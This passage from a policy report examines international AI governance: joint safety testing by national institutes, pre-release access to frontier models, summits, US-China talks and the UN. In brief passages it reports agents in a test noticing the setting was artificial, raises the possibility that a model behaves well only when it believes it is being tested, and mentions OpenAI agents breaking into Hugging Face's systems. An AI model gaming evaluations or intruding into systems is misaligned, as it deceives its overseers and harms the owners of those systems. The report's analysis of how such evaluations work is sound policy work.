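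The Korean and Singaporean institutes have since run a smaller joint test, described in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026). Two institutes can settle definitions more easily than nine. They tested whether agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work when nobody is attacking them, a subject that came directly from a problem in the larger exercise.

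### How much have the institutes agreed on?

In July 2026, two years and eight months after the Bletchley statement mentioned shared standards, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on good practice, as non-binding advice for outside testers. *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that testers score answers in the same way when they compare models. But it lets them vary the prompts if they want to find out the most a model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. That is sensible, but two institutes could follow the guidance and still get scores as far apart as those on the pilot's reading test.

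The guidance covers only tests that software can score automatically. It leaves out AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and the interpretation of results. It therefore excludes most of what a government would want to know about a biological weapon, including the kind of laboratory trial with novices described earlier. The network had reason to start with the simplest tests because its members had already had trouble agreeing on tests of school mathematics. It plans to turn to agents next, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

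In February 2026 the members listed practices they agreed on, such as stating a test's purpose in advance, reporting uncertainty and describing methods well enough for others to repeat them. They had not settled whether testers should use a "risk model", an explanation of how the ability being tested could lead to real harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records the objection that some tests, such as those on public question sets, don't measure risk. That is true, but without a risk model a score has no clear meaning for a minister. The French institute has since advised testers with limited resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it.

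### Why matching scores do not settle a risk

Suppose British and Japanese testers run the hacking puzzles on a new model, get identical scores and trust each other's work. They would know how often the model finds a hidden piece of text in a prepared computer system. As in the biological weapon example, they could still disagree about how many people would attack and how good the defences are. Hacking adds another unknown, because defenders may use the same model to find and fix flaws first.

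They would also have to decide which puzzles resemble a real attack. In the agent exercise, the better model looks capable on the easier set and weak on the harder one. A government could not tell from more precise scores which set is closer to a real attack.

Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. In the agent exercise, one agent was asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number. It complied and described the task as a simulation. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which the agents seemed aware that the setting was artificial. These tests may have exaggerated the danger, since an agent might have refused if it had thought the application was real. A more capable model could instead behave well only while it believed it was being tested, and the results would then understate the danger.

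In either case, two institutes that ran the same test would probably get the same misleading result. Their agreement would show that they had followed the same procedure, but they could both be wrong about how the model behaves in use. To catch this kind of error, institutes need some tests that differ, as the American and British tests of o1 did, as well as some whose results they can compare exactly.

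### Who can test a model before its release?

The network chose an openly available model for its pilot and two more for the language exercise, so no institute needed a company's permission. The agent exercise included one closed model. None of the three exercises tested a major company's newest system before release, the kind of testing the Bletchley statement was mainly about.

Governments depend on developers for access to frontier models. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to give the American government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before their release. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) presents the order as a sharp change of policy. The access is voluntary and goes to national security agencies, which cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order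 Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). OpenAI said within days that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

An official later said the administration had finalised the framework for these reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. In September the White House added another order and an accord with the industry. The vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

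Thirty days is enough for automated tests if the testers have prepared them in advance, but too short for a trial like the one with novices in a biology laboratory, which took eight weeks of practical work. It also leaves little time for foreign institutes to repeat a test and find out why their scores differ, which took the pilot's three teams weeks even with a public model. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) shows that the June order deals largely with cybersecurity. The reviews may therefore cover hacking more thoroughly than biology or loss of control.

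Two companies have also let outside testers work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access similar to its own employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions, and its other outside evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

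The comparison with banks is only partly right, because bank examiners usually work for a regulator that the bank cannot send away. Still, six people who can see a company's internal systems for months may learn things that a government agency would miss in 30 days. They can also publish their findings, which national security agencies are much less likely to do.

Publication matters most to governments outside the United States. A ministry in Nairobi or Bern can read METR's conclusions about an American model on the same day as officials in Washington. Testers could also share their methods, overall scores and uncertainties with the ministry, but it would not get the unreleased model, the redacted passages or the findings of American intelligence specialists. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* presents the Canadian institute's case for openness, but the institute would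 still withhold test material on chemical, biological and nuclear hazards and details of successful jailbreaks.

The results on the most severe risks are therefore the hardest for foreign governments to check. Years of shared code and contact between staff may give the network's members some of the trust they need to accept results they cannot check. But most countries that signed the New Delhi declaration have no institute in the network and have taken no part in its tests.

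## Do summits do this better than direct talks or the United Nations?

AI summits have done more than any other channel to give rival governments the same evidence, mainly through the International AI Safety Report. Direct talks between the United States and China are better suited to secret and military matters, and the United Nations reaches many more countries. None of these channels has led governments to agree on how likely or severe frontier risks are, although the United States and China have agreed that people should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

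### The case for summits

Defenders of summits argue that no leader wants to arrive with nothing to announce, so officials and companies settle questions they would otherwise put off. They say safety staff in a ministry or company also gain influence for a few months, because their boss needs something from them by the summit. Companies and rival governments then spend two days in the same building and can talk without arranging a separate meeting. These claims are plausible, but some of the results might have come about without a summit.

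The fixed date mattered for the companies' promise in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, as the Paris deadline arrived, and no other reason for the shared timing is obvious. The deadline had less effect on the leading companies Anthropic and OpenAI, which had published their first frameworks in 2023, months before the Seoul summit. Governments could also get promises without a summit. In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven American companies to make promises that included testing their models before release. Seoul added a due date, a promise to stop at a risk threshold, and companies from outside the United States.

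Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Britain already had a Frontier AI Taskforce, which became its institute, and President Biden had signed a broad executive order on AI two days before the summit opened. Both countries would probably have built something similar anyway, perhaps some months later. The network linking ten such bodies seems less likely to have formed without the Seoul meeting, where governments agreed to create it.

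The International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, is the summits' strongest result on this test. The UN would probably have set up its own scientific panel without the summits, but that panel first reported in July 2026, more than two years after the interim version of the safety report. Governments would therefore have had less shared evidence during two years of very fast progress, and the UN panel would have had less to build on.

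Officials make most of the decisions before the leaders arrive, as the Paris and New Delhi texts showed. A leader's attendance still puts pressure on the staff who prepare the meeting.

There is less evidence that summits give safety staff more influence. Velasco and colleagues thought summits had done this inside companies, but one later case suggests otherwise. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. That same month, its chief executive attended the New Delhi summit, where nobody had to explain a weaker safety framework. Summits probably help safety staff only while safety is on the agenda, if they help at all.

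Summits can bring rival governments together. At Bletchley Park, the American commerce secretary shared a stage with a Chinese vice-minister, and two weeks later Biden and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI. The summit may have made that agreement easier, but the two presidents would almost certainly have met without it. Governments can also work with AI companies without a summit. According to Brookings, the American institute made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

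### The case against

Critics say that each host can change the subject, and hosts have done so. But frontier risks might not have fared better elsewhere, since they also became a lower priority for the G7, a smaller and more stable group. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process, companies report on how they manage the risks of advanced AI. Officials updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but Brookings found no reference to it in the texts that G7 leaders adopted the next month.

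The complaint that summits have become trade fairs is true of New Delhi. But officials had agreed nearly all of the declaration's wording before the exhibition opened, so the fair doesn't explain why the declaration was weak. Trade fairs do more harm by taking up organisers' time.

The summit declarations are also not legally binding. This is a weak argument for the alternatives, because the American and Chinese announcements on AI and the G7 texts are not treaties either. A non-binding promise can still work if it is specific enough for others to check, but most of the language in the summit declarations is too vague to check.

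The most serious objection is that the United States rejects global governance of AI. Kratsios said so in New Delhi, and President Trump opposed global regulation again at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But his administration still joins international meetings and signs joint texts. In June it signed a joint statement on the opportunities of AI with 34 other countries, and in September it agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. It seems to object to common rules and to bodies that might write them, which is a bigger obstacle for the United Nations than for a summit. Even so, a summit has little chance of agreeing on a threshold that would require American companies to stop.

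### The Nuclear Security Summits

The Nuclear Security Summits show that meetings without legal force can change what governments do. In 2009 President Barack Obama set a goal of securing the world's vulnerable nuclear material within four years, to keep it away from terrorists. Leaders from 47 countries met in Washington in April 2010 for the first summit. The series ended after three more, in Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington in 2016.

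The joint communiqués were general and non-binding, much like the AI declarations. But governments also brought individual promises, which diplomats nicknamed "house gifts", and group promises, called "gift baskets". Ukraine promised in 2010 to give up all its highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb, by the next summit. The last shipment left in March 2012, a few days before leaders met in Seoul. At least a dozen countries gave up all their weapons-usable material in the years around the summits.

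Some of that material would have moved anyway, since the United States had been paying to remove uranium from research reactors for years, but the summits probably brought many of the removals forward. They also seem to have helped an amendment to the main treaty on protecting nuclear material get enough ratifications. The amendment had been waiting for them since 2005, and it came into force five weeks after the final summit.

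Nuclear security was an easier subject than frontier AI. Inspectors can weigh uranium and establish whether a country has any, so everyone could see whether Ukraine had kept its promise. There is no comparable measure of how dangerous an AI model is. Leaders already agreed that terrorists should not get a nuclear bomb, while AI companies and governments disagree about which capabilities are dangerous. The hosts also kept to one subject for six years, helped by a US president who sponsored the nuclear summits and stayed in office throughout.

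The nuclear series had limits that would matter for AI too. It left out most military stocks, which make up the bulk of the world's weapons-usable material. Russia, which has one of the two largest stocks, stayed away from the last meeting. But China attended every meeting, and despite its rivalry and disputes with the United States, it built a nuclear security training centre in Beijing with American help and opened it in March 2016.

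The organisers of the nuclear security summits knew that the 2016 meeting would be the last, so they had to decide who would continue the work. Governments adopted action plans for five international bodies, including the International Atomic Energy Agency and Interpol, and officials formed a contact group. Progress still slowed afterwards. The end of the leaders' meetings may have contributed, but countries had also dealt with the easiest material first. The AI summits have no planned end, so no host has had to arrange a handover, and there is no AI equivalent of the atomic agency to take over the work.

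### Direct talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks with leading to this agreement. The two governments then held no formal discussions of AI risks for about two years.

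The nuclear understanding is brief, and neither side can verify it, but it covers a danger that the summits have not addressed, since they deal almost entirely with civilian uses of AI. It also shows that governments can agree on a precaution without sharing evidence or tests, as neither president had to say how likely an AI system was to cause a nuclear launch.

#### From Beijing to Washington

Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 ended the pause. According to the better sources, he and Xi agreed only to hold talks, although some websites reported that they had signed an AI safety pact. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" and a plan for a dialogue between the governments, but didn't say what it would cover. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the dialogue's aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors. He thought talks could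 start within four to eight weeks.

They took about four months. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) reported that Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on the weekend of 19–20 September, and that the American side proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during that month's trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry evidently meant the first under the trade mechanism, since it did not count the 2024 Geneva talks.

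The trade setting gives the AI talks senior officials and a regular timetable, but it also ties them to the trade dispute. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If it collapses, the AI talks could stop for reasons unrelated to AI. A treasury secretary and a vice-premier for the economy also need technical staff with them to discuss how to test a model.

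Trump and Xi approved the plan during Xi's state visit to Washington a few days later. They established the dialogue, set the next round for November and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The two governments described their agreement differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House referred to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and expected the next exchange "by November 2026". The Chinese government referred to "AI" and expected the exchange "in November 2026". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that Beijing respected the American term, according to a broadcast report carried by the Chinese news site Qianlong. But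 elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than people, so a future text about it could mean very different things to its two signatories.

Neither government agreed to slow AI development, though their reasons differed. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, a newsletter by the American think tank SCSP (2026), reports that Trump wrote before the talks that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Xi called for joint efforts to prevent misuse and for AI to remain under human control. Earlier that month, China's foreign ministry had dismissed as "fearmongering" a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive for a joint slowdown in frontier development.

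#### The November round

It is unclear whether the round planned for November took place. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the next week would advance the dialogue. A fuller version of the story, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), adds that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

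Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, was much more cautious on the same day. He said officials had talked at a technical level and each side had heard the other's perspective, but there was nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). They could both be right, since Bessent was describing what he hoped for and Rubio was describing what had happened so far.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would extend the 2024 understanding well beyond nuclear weapons.

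The Chinese account does not mention an agreement on military use. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, says that Xi urged both countries to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Beijing may have agreed privately and preferred not to announce it, or Bessent may have presented a general remark as a commitment. Until both governments publish the same wording, the reported agreement is weaker than the agreed wording that the summits have produced.

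Neither account mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue. On 24 November, five days after the presidents met, a photo caption in the Chinese news outlet Caixin still described the round as due that month. Officials may have counted the discussions around Shenzhen as the November round, met quietly or missed the date. Gilad Abiri, who wrote the accompanying opinion article, thought the governments should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

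#### What an incident channel would need

The channel could be more useful than anything else the two countries have agreed to on AI. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in the summer of 2026 had instead got into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American attack. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the CISS research centre at Tsinghua University, had warned in May that governments could misread a malfunctioning AI system in this way. With a channel, an American official could call within hours and explain what had gone wrong.

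For the channel to work, each side needs to know who will answer, how quickly, and how much the caller has to reveal. Public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The person who answers also needs a reason to believe the caller, since a government that had deliberately launched an attack could use the channel to claim it was an accident.

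The two governments would also have to decide how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. With a low bar, each would regularly tell its main rival about the weaknesses of its own models, but a high bar might make the warning come too late. Choosing the bar would require a small amount of agreed judgment, the fourth degree, because they would have to name events that call for action. This would be much easier than agreeing on the Seoul ministers' thresholds, because an incident has already happened, whereas a threshold for a new model depends on a forecast.

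#### How far could the talks go?

Former American officials think the talks could also give Washington insight into China's advances in AI and the risks and weaknesses that come with them, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Beijing can hope to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to attend but also to say little.

Several Chinese specialists set out what they wanted around the time of the May meeting. Xiao called a sweeping framework unrealistic and proposed narrow projects, including technical exchanges on testing, joint rehearsals of an AI crisis, and talks on terminology. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, suggested extending the nuclear understanding to Britain, France and Russia, and adding operational detail for China and the United States. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wanted two-way exchanges on test methods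 and incident reports. She warned that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment frameworks the United States had defined alone.

Cai's condition is difficult for Washington. American companies build most of the leading models, American officials have tested more of them, and the simplest way to agree on measurement would be for China to adopt American methods. In November Bessent described some Chinese models as "dangerous" and an American lead as the best defence against them. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. American officials will find it hard to convince China that their safety tests are neutral while they are also trying to hold back its AI industry.

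Direct talks also exclude other countries. A private assessment by two governments would cover most frontier developers, but countries such as Kenya and Switzerland could not see the reasoning. They would have to trust the two countries with the most to gain from playing down the risks of their own models. Cai likewise says that global AI governance cannot be a closed club of a few powers.

### The UN Global Dialogue

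The UN Global Dialogue has the opposite strengths. The General Assembly created it, and its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings describes it as the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members took part alongside companies, civil society and researchers. The Swiss figure of more than 170 countries suggests that some members did not attend, but no AI summit has come close to either number.

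The programme had four themes: the opportunities of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. Frontier risks fell mainly under the third. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system. The American speaker, a White House adviser attending at working level, talked about adoption and economic growth. The European Union asked for a credible, independent scientific baseline, which is close to what this report calls agreed evidence.

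Before the session, the organisers consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first. Most others ranked safety first. Critics of the UN could take this as a sign that governments there will never give frontier risks much attention.

That reading is a little harsh. Most UN members have no frontier developer and nobody who can test a frontier model, so they may reasonably want skills before they discuss test results. Capacity-building could help with a shared risk assessment if it paid for testers in Nairobi or Dhaka. It could also mean data centres and training for farmers, which would not help governments agree on biological weapons, and the ranking does not show which kind the governments meant.

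The UN can decide by majority vote, which the summits have never tried. The General Assembly appointed its scientific panel over American opposition, so no single government can stop the panel from collecting evidence. Majority voting loses this advantage when governments need to agree on a judgment. A resolution that called some capability too dangerous to release would have little effect if the United States, where most frontier developers are based, had voted against it.

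On 23 July, Brookings discussed the Geneva session with policy specialists. Several were optimistic, saying that the panel's report had widened the UN's interest beyond capacity-building to safety and security. More than one thought governments in the Global South had their first real chance to influence AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and the way forward unclear. The Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so a new secretary-general will have to decide how hard to push for an extension.

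Two days of speeches to a full hall are a poor setting for comparing test results, and a delegate who admitted a weakness in a national system would be doing so publicly. The UN is better at showing where governments agree and giving the scientific panel an audience.

### Smaller groups and unofficial talks

#### The G7

When the G7 met at Évian, France, in June 2026, the French hosts invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and several smaller companies to a working lunch with the leaders. Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part as partner countries. A lunch of this size was closer to Sunak's second-day session at Bletchley Park than anything at the last two AI summits had been.

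G7 leaders adopted nine declarations, one of which called for a safer digital space for children, with age-appropriate systems and joint measures against AI-generated abuse images. Their other discussions of AI dealt with supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents. The G7 governments trust each other enough to exchange sensitive findings, and all are linked to the institutes' network, some only through the EU. They could probably agree on measurements sooner than any larger group. But China isn't a member, so they would still be assessing only part of the world's frontier AI.

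#### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed this organisation in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement at a conference in Shanghai a year later. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a platform for deepening cooperation on innovation. China also released an action plan at the conference, covering eight areas, including security governance.

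The organisation is too new to judge. It could provide a permanent staff for work that now passes from one summit host to the next, and its members may find Chinese models and test methods easier to get than American ones. If they adopted those methods while the institutes' network developed others, the world would have two sets of measurements. China has also looked for partners outside its own organisation. At a UN-backed AI conference in Geneva in July 2026, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, invited organisations worldwide to pool their test methods and benchmarks. By accepting, Western testers could find out with little effort whether they and Chinese testers get the same score from the same open model.

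#### Unofficial expert dialogues

Experts from rival countries also meet without a mandate from their governments. They can try out an idea that a diplomat could not mention, and nobody is embarrassed if it fails. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), an interview with R. David Edelman, draws on his seven years in an unofficial American–Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. That dialogue continued through the two years when the governments held no formal talks on AI risks. Edelman and his host discuss the two countries' shared worries about cyberattacks and biological risks.

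Some meetings are half official. About 40 people attended one in Beijing in August 2026, including staff from Chinese government departments and figures from American business and strategic circles. It covered AI, trade, health and food security, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026). Other contacts are with companies. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety group based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October to discuss international cooperation on AI risks with OpenAI staff.

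None of these people can commit a government, and any who have access to classified evidence can't share it. They can do useful preparation, such as comparing definitions or agreeing on a harmless test that both sides could run. Whether officials use the results depends on who is in power, and outsiders can rarely trace a policy back to a private conversation.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | Who is present | What they can say in confidence | Highest degree of agreement within reach |
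|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Dozens of governments, usually including both AI powers; leading companies; some civil society | A little, in small side sessions | Evidence for nearly all; measurement for the institutes' network |
| US–China talks | Two governments, no companies | The most, though each fears helping a rival | Judgment on a few narrow dangers |
| UN Global Dialogue | All UN members, companies, civil society | Almost nothing | Evidence |
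| G7 | Seven rich democracies, the EU and guests | A good deal | Measurement, and perhaps judgment, among allies |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 signatories, no major Western democracy | Unknown | Wording; measurement if members share test methods |
| Unofficial dialogues | Experts, sometimes with officials | A good deal, but no state secrets | None for governments; drafts of definitions and tests |

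The last column is a judgement about what each channel could do under present politics, and the US–China entry is the least certain. The two governments could go further than anyone else because they have the most information and have direct power over most frontier developers. So far they have one short understanding on nuclear weapons, a reported understanding on military AI that only one side has described, and a channel that may not have staff yet.

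The hard part is combining confidentiality with a wide membership. A government will describe a serious weakness to one or two governments it trusts, or to a rival if silence looks more dangerous, but not to a hundred governments at once. Summits have sometimes dealt with this by holding a small session inside a large meeting, but the one at Bletchley Park left out China, the country whose absence matters most for frontier risks.

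The channels also depend on each other. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, published an essay on coexistence with the United States. The essay cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence that AI capabilities were advancing quickly and that the risks had become global. It then argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards effective governance. It thus used evidence from the summits to argue for talks between the two governments, one of which had declined to support the latest edition of the report.

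Direct talks cannot replace the summits either, because the governments involved publish so little of what they discuss. If the incident channel had existed in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI's agents had got into a Chinese network, Washington could have warned Beijing within hours. The other 191 members of the UN would have learned about it only if one of the two governments had told them.

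## How could the summits be redesigned to keep frontier risk in view?

The most detailed plan for reforming the summits is a memo that Velasco and colleagues published in January 2025, the month before the Paris summit. They wanted the series to stay focused on the most capable AI systems because no other forum specialised in them. The memo's thirty authors included Yoshua Bengio, Henry de Zoete, who had led the British government's work on the Bletchley Park summit, and two Google DeepMind employees, who had some interest in the outcome. The memo proposes giving leading companies a place in the most important discussions and holding extra meetings on Bengio's scientific report. Not all the authors agreed with every recommendation.

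### A core track of sixteen members

Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. The core track ("Track 1") would deal with the governance of the most capable systems. A small group of governments would make the decisions there, with the leading AI companies present, possibly as observers. Any political declaration would concentrate on this track's subjects. The host would invite many more countries to the open track ("Track 2"), which would look at how AI can serve the public.

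Governments could qualify for the core through their AI capabilities, legal power over leading developers, supply of experts or experience of regulation. On this basis, the memo suggests sixteen members: Australia, Britain, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United States.

Eleven of the sixteen members on the list are the parties that backed the testing plan at Bletchley Park, so the biggest change from Sunak's small session would be adding China and India. Five of the memo's authors worked for organisations in China, so at least some Chinese experts could accept the arrangement, though they did not represent the Chinese government. The list has no member from Africa or Latin America, not even Kenya, which belongs to the institutes' network.

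With two tracks, a host could add subjects without taking time from frontier risks. In 2025, France could have put jobs and culture in the open track while sixteen delegations discussed the thresholds that ministers had promised in Seoul.

The core members might still have chosen to discuss something other than frontier risk. All sixteen signed the Bletchley Declaration, but fourteen also signed the much weaker Paris statement, and the United States had reportedly asked France to leave existential risk out of that statement. A core track would reserve time for frontier risk even when the host had other interests, but it would not help much if the most powerful member wanted to avoid the subject.

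### The options

Velasco and colleagues compared eighteen ways of organising a summit series, most of them already in use somewhere.

| Decision | Option | Example | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Fixed rotation | G7 | Everyone knows who is next | A country's turn may come when it isn't ready |
| | Bidding and a vote | UN climate conferences | Hosts arrive with a plan and the money | Favours rich countries; contests cause tension |
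| | Turns by region | UN conferences, G20 | Spreads the role around the world | Regions differ in capacity and interests |
| | Joint hosting | Seoul | Shares costs and experience | Co-hosts can block each other |
| Secretariat | Host's own staff | G7, G20 | Cheap and flexible | Records and knowledge get lost |
| | Small lasting team plus host's staff | OECD's work for the G20 | Some memory; host keeps control | Needs regular money |
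| | Formal, independent office | ASEAN, UN | Strongest continuity; can track promises | Expensive; rivals may distrust its parent body |
| Guests | Host decides | AI summits so far | Quick; suits the host's agenda | Inconsistent; can look like favouritism |
| | Fixed membership | G7, OECD | Focused talks, stronger commitment | A few powers may dominate |
| | Fixed core plus guests | None named | Continuity with some variety | Friction between members and guests |
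| | Everyone | UN | Broad legitimacy | Weak results |
| Agenda | Host decides | AI summits so far | Clear responsibility | Unfinished work gets dropped |
| | Parallel workstreams | G20, Paris | Specialists keep working as the main subject changes | Hard to coordinate |
| | Successive hosts plan together | EU presidency | Predictable for 18 months | Bigger countries may dominate |
| | Steering committee | Global Partnership on AI | Long-term focus | Members may disagree, or have no real influence |
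| Frequency | Annual, with working groups | None named | Light burden | Slow to respond |
| | About every six months | First AI summits | Frequent contact between leaders | Strains hosts and poorer countries |
| | Annual, with an interim meeting | None named | Leaders and specialists both get time | Creates two tiers of countries |

In the EU example in the table, three countries that hold the presidency one after another share an agenda. The Global Partnership on AI is an older intergovernmental initiative, now based at the OECD.

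### Choosing a host

The memo's proposal combines bidding with regional rotation. Core members from the region whose turn it was could offer to host, and all core members would vote two years before the summit. Candidates would have to explain what they wanted to achieve, so members could ask about frontier risks before choosing, which nobody does at present.

However, the proposal doesn't fit the list of members. Seven of the sixteen are European, six are from Asia and the Pacific, and two are North American. The United Arab Emirates would be the only candidate from the Middle East, and Africa would have no candidate when its turn came. Velasco and colleagues also prefer neutral venues, because both AI powers are more likely to attend summits there. But Switzerland isn't on their list, so it could not have bid for 2027. Both problems would disappear if any participating country could bid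 and only the core voted.

### Keeping a record

For the secretariat, Velasco and colleagues chose the middle option, a small team that stays on through several summits and works alongside the host's officials. The team could grow if the series did. Governments usually sign a treaty first, which creates an office to organise the meetings, as with the UN climate conferences. The AI summits began without a treaty or a permanent office, which saved time and money but could complicate later negotiations over creating one.

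Which organisation hosts the office also matters. The OECD has the staff and experience to run one, but China, one of the two AI powers, is not a member.

Even three or four people could have helped after Seoul. They would have known that ministers hoped to have threshold proposals ready by Paris, and could have asked the French hosts every month who was writing them. France could still have ignored the question, but it would have had to do so deliberately.

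### Three hosts and a committee

Under the memo's plan, a committee of core members would write a plan covering several years and set the agenda for the core track, while each host would set the agenda for the open track. The previous, current and next hosts would also work together as a troika, which for Geneva would be India, Switzerland and the Emirates. After the summit, India would leave and the 2029 host would join, so each country would help plan three summits in a row.

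The troika would be easy to set up because recent hosts already work in pairs. The committee would be harder, since France and India, which both broadened the agenda as hosts, would sit on it with the United States. Hosts would also keep the final say over what their summit produces. Even if a committee had put thresholds on the agenda in Paris, the French hosts could have published a declaration without them. Velasco and colleagues presumably left hosts this power because few leaders would want to pay for a summit that other governments controlled.

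### Would more structure cost political support?

Velasco and colleagues take this objection seriously. They think political will matters more than any particular design, and they credit the summits' loose format with winning it. A leader who can shape a summit puts effort and prestige into it, and that prestige helps negotiators get promises from other countries. With too many rules, a host might lose interest and guests might stay away. They add that determined leaders in Britain and France could also have produced the early success.

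France and India had as much freedom as Britain did as hosts, and both attracted many leaders, but neither used that freedom to get commitments on frontier risks. Freedom for the host therefore seems to win support for holding a summit, whatever its subject. The shift away from frontier risks came with new hosts and a new American government. A lack of structure doesn't explain it, because the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits produced the strongest texts of the series without a permanent office or fixed membership.

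No leader now sponsors the AI summits as Obama did the nuclear security summits, and the current US administration objects to bodies that might write common rules. It would probably accept a few shared staff more easily than a committee with votes. The small secretariat and the troika are therefore the best places to start, although they would do less to keep frontier risk in view than the core track.

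### How often should governments meet?

Velasco and colleagues favoured annual summits with a meeting in between, where ministers and specialists from the core countries would review earlier promises and new scientific findings. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *AIGI Spring Newsletter*, after the Paris summit De Zoete called for summits every six months instead, because companies were releasing new models every quarter. The Future of Life Institute (2026), in its recommendations for New Delhi, also asked for a regular schedule with shorter gaps between summits.

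A simple calculation shows what is at stake. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, task length would grow between two meetings by a factor of

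2^(months between meetings ÷ months per doubling).

The Future of Life Institute used an older METR estimate of seven months. The table compares the two.

| Time between meetings | Growth if length doubles every 3.6 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 16 months (New Delhi to Geneva) | 22 times | 4.9 times |

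If the best model at the time of the New Delhi summit could do a task that takes a person one working day, then at the faster rate the best model at the time of the Geneva summit could do one that takes 22 working days, or about a month. Ministers who had asked for tests of one-day tasks would by then learn little from the results.

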